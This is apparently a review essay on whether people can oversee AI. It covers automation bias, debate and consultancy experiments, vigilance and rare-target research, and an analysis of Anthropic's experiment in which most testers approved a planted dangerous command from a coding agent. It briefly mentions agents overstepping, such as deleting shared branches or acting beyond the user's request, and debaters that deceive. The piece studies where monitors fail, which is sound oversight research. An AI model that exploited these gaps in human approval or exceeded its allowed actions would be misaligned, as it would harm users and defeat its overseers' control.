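Two reviews are standard references. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in 2010 that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed mostly medical studies in 2012 and estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. That effect is much smaller than in the simulators or the mammogram study, so the 65% figure is not good evidence of how often people typically follow bad advice. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that a heavy mental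 load makes the bias worse, but that it also occurs when people have only one task.

### What training and accountability changed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested remedies. They ran 48 students alone and 48 pairs through four simulated flights, again with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The "co-pilot" in each pair helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems. The experimenters told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. They also told a third group to verify, and taught them about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

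Only the lesson about automation bias clearly reduced the number of false instructions participants followed. Those who received it followed 2.6 of the six on average, compared with 3.3 for those ordered to verify and 3.8 for those given the ordinary training. The second crew member and the on-screen reminder had no effect, and none of the measures reduced omission errors.

This fits the conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate", since people who learned about it still followed more than two in five of the false instructions. The split between the two kinds of error also makes sense. A false instruction appears at a definite moment, when a person can remember what she learned, but to catch a fault that triggers no alert, she would have to keep checking throughout. Warning the programmer about AI critics might well help with bugs that the critic invents,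 but it would probably do little for bugs that the critic misses.

Accountability has a similar record. When Mosier and colleagues imposed it on pilots in an experiment, performance did not change significantly. A later analysis of the same data showed that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. These pilots may simply be more careful people. Even if feeling accountable does lead pilots to check more, these results don't show that an employer can create that feeling by announcing that staff will answer for their mistakes. Goddard and colleagues were more hopeful and listed accountability among the measures that can reduce the bias, along with design choices such as where advice appears on the screen.

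### Human judges in debate and consultancy

Alignment researchers began from a different worry, that a judge who cannot check an answer will believe whoever argues best. The first results with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer about a long text they had not read in full. The arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments, and people did about equally well with the arguments and without them.

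Michael and colleagues had nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story, but the judge could ask them questions, stated her probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, where a single adviser was right half the time.

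In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, so neither debater could answer her last piece of reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser should do better. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

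In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues did find that debate helped when the debaters were language models. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, against a baseline of 60%. As consultants became stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

These studies show that an opponent helps a judge to resist a persuasive liar, but they provide much less evidence about deference. If an adviser is right half the time, a judge who always agrees scores 50%, no better than tossing a coin, so she has a strong reason to pay attention. The design is practical for researchers because it gives them as many cases of bad advice as of good.

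Suppose the odd detail the programmer noticed is three times as likely to appear in an unsafe function as in a safe one. In a laboratory experiment where half of the functions the adviser calls safe are unsafe, the detail leaves a 25% chance that the function is safe, and she rejects it. Outside the laboratory, if the adviser is right nine times in ten, that chance is 75%, and she may let the function through. She would also have less reason to look for such details. So a judge could do well in a consultancy experiment and still miss most of a good model's errors.

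Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a more realistic baseline, which they called open consultancy. The AI chooses which answer to defend, so it is right about as often as it would be in ordinary use. However, the judges were language models, not people.

### What made the human–AI teams successful

Bowman and colleagues had already paired people with a model that simply gave its own answers. Participants chatted with it about multiple-choice questions, some from an exam benchmark called MMLU and others about a short story they had only five minutes to consult. Individuals working with the model did better than either the person or the model could alone.

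| Accuracy (%) | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66 | 67 |
| Person with model | 75 | 77 |

Participants believed they were catching the model's errors. They learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic, and they restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether it contradicted itself. But they were too sure of the results. On the exam questions where their pooled answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

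In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found little sign that cross-examination had helped with the exam questions. Conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when they led to a right answer and 5.6 when they led to a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants did not consult the model. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may have come from a simple policy of answering if you know and otherwise going with the model.

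An invented example shows how this policy can beat both the person and the model without anyone checking anything. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions on a four-option exam and guesses at the rest. Alone she scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 47.5%. The model gets 60% right on any kind of question. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on everything else, she scores

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%.

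That is 12 points better than the model, though she caught no mistakes on the questions where she needed its help. Suppose a new version has learned the 30% that she knows and is otherwise no better. It scores 72% alone, and she adds nothing. An experiment with the first model would have looked like successful oversight, but the benefit came from her general knowledge. Developers remove that advantage as they train models on more of what people know.

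The transcripts cannot prove that participants worked this way. Hard questions probably produce both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would give the same pattern even if cross-examination helped.

The policy also doesn't explain the result for the stories. Few participants could have known those answers in advance, and the length of a conversation was unrelated to accuracy. Participants asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them. Unlike the people in the flight simulator, who also had a reliable source to check against, they used theirs. One likely reason is that the model on its own was right only about 60% of the time when asked directly, so its errors often reminded them to check.

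### A model that was right 75% of the time

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own and told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions came from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on what they already knew. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry".

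In the preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited online each talked to GPT-3.5 about four questions. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants received the questioning strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants, such as asking about each option separately. Half also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. People who only talked to the model answered 69% of questions correctly, significantly below the model's own 75%. Those who also read the arguments answered 73% correctly, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

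The published paper reports only these totals. Recchia and colleagues' 2025 preprint also reports that on questions where the model's own answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not. Such questions were only a quarter of the set, so an improvement on them barely changes the total. The flight simulator showed the opposite pattern, with a better average concealing many more missed faults.

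The finding needs a proper test before anyone relies on it. The analysis was exploratory, and a planned test of whether the arguments helped people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones found no significant effect. People who read both arguments also gave probabilities further from the truth overall, because they were more hesitant about a model that was usually right. Still, Kenton and colleagues saw a similar benefit with AI judges when the overseen model was wrong. Their judges became less accurate when the model was right, but Recchia and colleagues found no such drop.

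Some participants in the preliminary experiment did catch errors. In 72 cases, they answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from different lines of questioning, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives competently.

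The main experiment gave 106 British freelancers a better chance to notice GPT-4's errors. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they first gave a probability for each possible answer, then revised their probabilities after reading an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and revised their probabilities again. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that were meant to help them check its answer. For the Lojban sentence, these included questions about the exact meaning of the two verbs on which the translations differed.

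The extra guidance did not help. Participants who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, and the others 74%, a difference well within chance. In the first of two recruitment waves, participants with the guidance did slightly worse. Experts later judged that, when the model had been wrong, only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after 20 minutes of trying to verify it. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so they could partly tell the two apart. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct. Another, unable to resolve a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

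Someone who weighs evidence well will sometimes find misleading evidence and become more confident in a false answer. But her average confidence across many false answers should fall, because evidence tends to point towards the truth. A rise in the average therefore suggests that participants read support into what they found, or took a failure to find objections as support, which is why Recchia and colleagues call it confirmation bias. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was wrong on the very questions where a web search also misleads people.

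These participants did look at other information, so a rule requiring them to check would not have helped. In the second wave, they earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but confidence in the model's wrong answers still rose. Mosier and colleagues found something similar when they imposed accountability on pilots.

The preprint also describes ten people who answered the same questions with web search but no AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The group without AI answers was tiny, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. If the pattern holds in a larger sample, seeing the model's answer first moves both good and bad researchers' scores towards the model's own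 accuracy. An organisation that can identify its best checkers would then make them less accurate by showing them the model's answer first.

Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about stronger methods, such as a debate with several rounds. But they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy, and they suggest that future studies use open consultancy as the baseline. They add that a judge may be biased by the model's answer without seeing it. A judge assessing whether a highly capable model is trustworthy can guess what the model would reply, and may start out inclined to agree.

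### Learning from the right answers

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if somebody tells them when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions, and the researchers used the fifth to measure how much people relied on it. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. When they did not see the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

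Without feedback, people did not catch even an assistant that was always wrong, which should be about the easiest kind to catch. Their reliance tended to be high from the start rather than building gradually, and it fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the first experiment, assistants that had been right four times in a row moved people about as far when they then argued for a false answer as they did overall, although only 24 participants saw this happen. Across the experiments there was little sign that true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, except with people who were already very confident. This suggests that a judge who hears only one side can't count on the truth to sound better, but it does not refute the case for debate, because the assistants faced no opponent.

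Two of the encouraging oversight studies gave participants this kind of feedback. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every session so that they could adjust their strategy. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question, although their accuracy rose by less than a percentage point between the first and second halves of their work. Bowman and colleagues listed this feedback as a limitation, because scalable oversight is meant for questions where nobody can give the overseer the right answer afterwards.

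## Can people who approve or monitor actions stay alert for rare dangers?

People who approve or monitor actions mostly can't stay alert for dangers when nearly everything they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 910 of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command when a coding agent asked them to. Tiredness explains only part of this, since most testers who saw the command early in a session also approved it. Human factors researchers have studied several other causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

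### What declines during a watch

The observers in Norman Mackworth's clock test reported about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 73% over the remaining hour and a half. Klein and Feltmate recount that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling observers how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Noyes adds that shorter spells of work helped, as did amphetamines in the short term.

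Psychologists have disagreed since the early 1960s about why observers detect fewer signals over time. In signal detection theory, either the observer's sensitivity (d′) falls or her criterion, the threshold for reporting a signal, rises. A higher threshold reduces both hits and false alarms, while lower sensitivity reduces hits without a matching fall in false alarms.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that the threshold for reporting a signal rises. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity falls. Their test used a clock hand that paused briefly instead of jumping. When Mackworth later compared the two kinds of clock, sensitivity fell only with the pausing hand. A review of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 found losses of sensitivity in many kinds of tasks.

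The observer may also simply stop looking for a while. During such a lapse she reports nothing, so she has no hits and no false alarms, which in the totals looks like a mix of a higher threshold and lower sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent studies that measured how responses varied with signal strength. The first study found higher thresholds, lower sensitivity and lapses, but later ones found only higher thresholds and lapses to be reliable causes.

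One reason for the confusion is that people on watch raise hardly any false alarms. An observer who raised none in the first half hour can't raise fewer in the second. If her threshold for responding rises, only her hits fall, so d′ drops as if she had become less sensitive. Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals, and added words for other animals to tempt them into false alarms. When they compared responses to these words with responses to the targets, the threshold rose over time but sensitivity held steady. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls. But anyone who wants to know why a reviewer has stopped objecting needs to show her some harmless commands that look dangerous.

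### When approving almost everything is reasonable

A high threshold is not necessarily a fault. Signal detection theory also gives the best place to put it. Suppose a share p of an agent's commands are dangerous, and the programmer weighs how much more typical each command looks of dangerous ones than of safe ones. She should refuse when that ratio is greater than

(1 − p)/p × (cost of refusing a safe command)/(cost of approving a dangerous one).

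If one command in a thousand is dangerous, and approving it would be 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one, a reviewer should refuse only commands that look at least 999/100, or about ten, times as typical of dangerous commands as of safe ones. If half of all commands were dangerous, that threshold would fall to 1/100, and she should refuse even a command that looked 100 times as typical of safe commands as of dangerous ones.

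How many dangers she then catches depends on her sensitivity. With one dangerous command in a thousand and the same costs, the usual model gives these results for a reviewer who sets her threshold perfectly:

| Sensitivity (d′) | Dangerous commands refused | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 77% | 1.2% |

A reviewer with a d′ of 1 approves 96% of the dangerous commands, and by this calculation she is right to. If her employer tells her to be more careful, most of the extra commands she refuses will be safe. To catch many more dangerous commands without refusing too many safe ones, she has to tell the two apart better, for instance because the prompt states plainly which files the command will delete and whether anyone can recover them.

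### Complacency and steady machines

Mackworth's observers only had to watch, but a programmer who supervises a coding agent usually has her own work to do as well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiment on this situation. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator. In the main condition, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected faults.

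*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first part of this work. The researchers told 24 participants that the system was not completely reliable and that they had to deal with any fault it missed. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The system caught 14 in every block for some participants, nine in every block for others, and alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next for the rest.

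People whose system alternated soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. People whose system never varied caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether the system left them two faults per block or seven, so having too few faults to catch can't be the only reason they did badly. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of a machine that behaves consistently and then stop revising it. When the system shut down for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used the steady version improved but still did worse than the others.

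The second, more encouraging finding is that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This suggests that an organisation would do better to have a dedicated reviewer than to ask programmers for approvals while they work on something else. However, that reviewer would be in the same position as Mackworth's observers, and the sessions in this experiment lasted only half an hour.

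Even the better of the two steady systems missed one fault in eight. A coding agent's requests are harmless far more often than seven times in eight, and Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to remain a problem at reliabilities of 99% or more.

### Rare targets and repeated warnings

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes traditional vigilance tasks, in which the signal is brief, from screening tasks such as reading mammograms, in which the image remains visible until the reader responds. The double jump in the clock test is over in a moment, so that test is a good model for watching an agent's log scroll past. A request for approval stays on the screen until somebody answers it, so screening is a better model for approving an agent's commands.

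Screeners miss rare things even when they have as much time as they want. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search pictures somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

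Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. They had 20 people look for tools among other objects, and gave half of them a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of pictures contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Those with the key had missed 27% before correcting themselves, so they often knew at once that they had answered wrongly. A coding agent could likewise wait a few seconds before running an irreversible command, so that the programmer can cancel it.

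That would help only someone who had noticed the danger. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds on average, while a radiologist may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and the researchers doubted that hasty answers could explain errors in radiology. But rarity matters in radiology too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later reviewed the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

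Attention may wander during these searches, as it does during a watch. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to it. But when clear examples become scarce, people can also widen their idea of what counts as a target, as they did in experiments cited in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). Cox examines whether feedback determines which effect occurs. A reviewer who never learns how her decisions turned out might therefore start to object to harmless commands.

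How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A programmer who has learned to watch for commands that delete files could easily miss the first command that publishes a password.

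Computer security researchers have studied a related problem called habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply at the second showing and fell further after that. People habituated less to warnings whose appearance changed.

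Habituated users still heed some warnings. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Chrome users continued past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, but past only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings often concern harmless sites, which may be why people took them less seriously. The warnings' design or differences between the browsers' users probably mattered too, because Firefox users continued past only a third of certificate warnings.

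### One dangerous command

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering article, called the result "approval fatigue". The company's remedy was auto mode, in which a second AI model examines the riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers and published an experiment to support the change.

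An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose, and knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the verdicts of the automated check on the same commands. Its published totals give the full breakdown:

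| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests. The check performed equally well throughout the session.

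Human factors researchers would expect that decline, but it accounts for little of the failure. Even the early testers caught only 17% of the commands, so 83% would still have got through if every tester had done as well. Mackworth's observers, by contrast, detected about 85% of signals at first, and their detection rate then fell by a seventh.

They may already have been in the habit of approving requests. People using Claude Code for their own work approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in the engineering article. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let certain commands run without a request, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

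### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The test environment may also have made people careless, since a dangerous command can do little damage in a project that exists only for a study. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

The fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through more than 50 requests may have been quick to approve them from the start. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group.

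A more basic gap is that the announcement gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. Without one, we can't tell whether their 13.6% comes from people who can't recognise a dangerous command or from people who recognise it fairly well but rarely object. The engineering article gives false-alarm rates only for the automated check, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, so it catches most of these without blocking many ordinary actions.

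The missing number also determines how to explain the decline. One can borrow a rate from ordinary use, where people refuse 3% of requests, and treat all of these refusals as false alarms. Early in a session, a tester who refuses 17% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones has

d′ = z(0.17) − z(0.03) = −0.95 + 1.88 = 0.93.

If after 50 requests she still refuses 3% of safe commands but only 5% of dangerous ones, her d′ is −1.64 + 1.88, or 0.24, which means she can barely tell the two apart.

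If her sensitivity stayed at 0.93 and only her threshold rose, then to refuse just 5% of dangerous commands she must also have cut her refusals of safe ones from 3% to about 0.5%. Her threshold would then be close to the best one for someone with a d′ of 1. When one command in a thousand is dangerous, that person refuses 4% of dangerous commands and 0.3% of safe ones. On this account, she has learned that this agent's requests are nearly always fine and has sensibly become less willing to refuse them.

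If lapses are the cause, she judges the requests she reads as well as before but reads fewer than a third as many. Her refusals of safe commands then fall in the same proportion as her refusals of dangerous ones, from 3% to about 0.9%. So the same drop in detection could leave her refusing 3%, 0.9% or 0.5% of safe commands, depending on the cause. The testers probably answered tens of thousands of harmless requests in total. If the company that ran the study kept those answers, Anthropic could calculate how often the testers refused safe commands.

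The 3% is only a stand-in for the testers' rate. Some refusals in ordinary use are justified, and others have nothing to do with danger, as when a user changes her mind. If the testers' rate was lower, their sensitivity was better than 0.93 to begin with.

### Shared blind spots

The breakdown of verdicts also shows that testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (15%) but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%). Anthropic does not discuss this difference. If refusals had been unrelated to the check's mistakes, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large.

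People and software therefore tended to miss the same commands. The testers were working with ordinary permission requests, so they weren't copying the check. Presumably some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the model. The pattern also suggests that at least some testers read what they were approving, since people who refuse without reading would refuse both groups of commands equally often.

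This is discouraging for the design of safeguards. Shah and colleagues' safety plan for Google DeepMind relies on different detection methods failing in different cases. Here, the check alone caught 937 commands, and the check and the testers together caught 943, so requiring a person to approve every command would have stopped another six in a thousand.

A careful reviewer might do better than the typical testers in the experiment, which covered only one setting, and an expert reviewing a change to a bank's database might do much better. The engineering article concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who do examine every action, and both articles recommend human review where the stakes are high.

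Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

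In a comment titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. He wants outside confirmation of the separate claim that auto mode protects the agent against malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.

Neither of Anthropic's articles cites research on vigilance, complacency or rare targets. The company found the decline over a session independently, with a larger sample than most laboratory studies. But since the 1960s, vigilance researchers have treated false alarms as essential to interpreting such a decline, and anyone who had read their work would have known to report them.

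### Planted tests

Anthropic's experiment planted a dangerous command among real requests. Airports routinely use the same method, with software called threat image projection. It inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require it. Employers use it to train screeners and to find those who miss too many of these images.

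Planted targets also seem to improve detection directly. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people slow down and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which professional screeners examined five sets of bags, with many weapons in the fourth. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, in which weapons were rare again.

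Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the planted targets through the work instead of bunching them. In one experiment, people searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Detection of real targets rose from 69% to 74%, with very few false alarms. People improved mostly at finding the letter that the researchers planted more often. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the planted letter.

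This is a serious limitation for anyone supervising an AI agent. A company can plant commands that delete a database, and programmers will probably get better at noticing them, but the company can't plant a kind of danger that nobody has thought of. Becker and colleagues leave open whether a varied set of weapons might improve people's ability to spot weapons in general.

The method also adds work for reviewers. In these experiments, planted targets made up between a sixth and a quarter of everything people saw, and a programmer would probably not put up with a fake dangerous command in one of every six requests. The real targets were also far more common than dangerous commands are likely to be, so the benefit might be different at realistic rates.

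However, even a few planted commands would help an organisation measure how attentive its auditors are. It needs to know this before it can judge any answer to AISI's question of how to keep auditors attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. If it planted both dangerous commands and harmless ones that look alarming, such as deleting a temporary folder, it could count how often its staff catch the dangerous ones and how often they raise false alarms.

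### Breaks and changes of task

Rest is the best-established remedy for a decline in alertness over time. Half-hour breaks helped in Mackworth's study, and Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Rotating reviewers should have a similar effect.

Rest and rotation help people who monitor well at the start of a shift and become less alert over time, but they do little for people who never took the requests seriously. If every tester in Anthropic's experiment had been as fresh as the early ones, the share of dangerous commands refused would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

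The equivalent for complacency is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this as one of the well-supported ways to prevent it. For example, a programmer might do every tenth database change herself. This would also slow her loss of skill, but it would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

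### Fewer and weightier requests

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work and 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, and they probably do. But the 39% does not show that people would notice a rare danger in a plan. A user who rejects a plan may only want the work done differently. Flawed plans are also likely to be much more common than dangerous commands, so the low-prevalence effect would be weaker for plans even if people paid the same attention to both.

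Some dangers can't appear in a plan. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its records, a user asked an AI agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. She could have read a plan to "clean up old branches" carefully and still approved it.

A better argument for fewer requests is that a filter makes dangerous actions more common among those that remain. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a check with the error rates in Anthropic's engineering article would flag about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. If the programmer has to decide only about those 48, one in six is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. She then has a good reason to read each request, and she should refuse on far weaker evidence of danger. In Fleck and Mitroff's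 experiment, people without a correction key missed 31% of targets when 2% of the pictures contained one, and 19% when 10% did.

The check would miss about two of the ten dangerous actions, and no one would see them. Judging by the 116 commands that the check missed, people asked to approve everything would seldom catch those either. After a block in auto mode, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

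Asking monitors a different question might also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that looked most like a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned in a later study when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. Airports can't make much use of this because they can't open every bag. An auditor of AI agents, however, could pick the most suspicious action from each day's log and pass it to a colleague to investigate, without having to decide whether anything was wrong. The colleague would still face the yes-or-no decision, but only for a handful of cases, with time to look into each one.

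## Does assistance from an AI make human overseers more accurate?

People are usually more accurate with AI assistance than without it. But when the AI is the better judge, people who make the final decision with its help tend to be less accurate than the AI alone. The result also depends on what the AI shows them. In some experiments, people who saw quotations from sources did better than people who saw the AI's conclusions and arguments.

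### Appropriate reliance and complementarity

Human factors researchers call the aim appropriate reliance. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), John Lee and Katrina See defined it in 2004 as trust that matches what a system can do. HCI researchers tend to judge it case by case. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines it as accepting an AI's answer when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong. The two definitions can conflict. If an AI critic is right about nine functions in ten and a programmer knows nothing else about them, always following the critic is appropriate under the first definition but counts as over-reliance under the second whenever the critic is wrong.

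Complementarity is a stricter test, because the person and the AI together must outperform whichever of them does better alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue that a rational developer would pair a person with an AI only if the pairing brought some benefit.

A little arithmetic shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose the AI is right in a share A of cases. The person corrects a share c of its errors, but also spoils a share s of its right answers by overruling them. Together they score

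A + c(1 − A) − sA.

Suppose an overseer corrects half of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 60% of the time, her corrections raise accuracy by 20 percentage points, but that gain disappears if she also changes a third of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, her corrections add five points, and wrongly changing one right answer in 18 cancels the gain. At 99%, wrongly changing about one in 200 cancels it.

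Accuracy is only one reason to keep a person involved. Comparing a person and an AI together with the AI alone assumes that the AI could safely decide by itself, but overseers are often there because it can't. An organisation might accept slightly lower accuracy if the person sometimes caught a disastrous error, which she can only do if she doesn't simply copy the AI.

### What 106 experiments found

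*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table shows average differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average difference (g) |
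|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, on creating content | +0.19 |

The figure for creating content rests on only 34 results and could easily be zero. The others are statistically reliable.

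Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with a study in which people and an AI picked out fake hotel reviews and identified birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which means they corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, though these averages can't show how each person decided.

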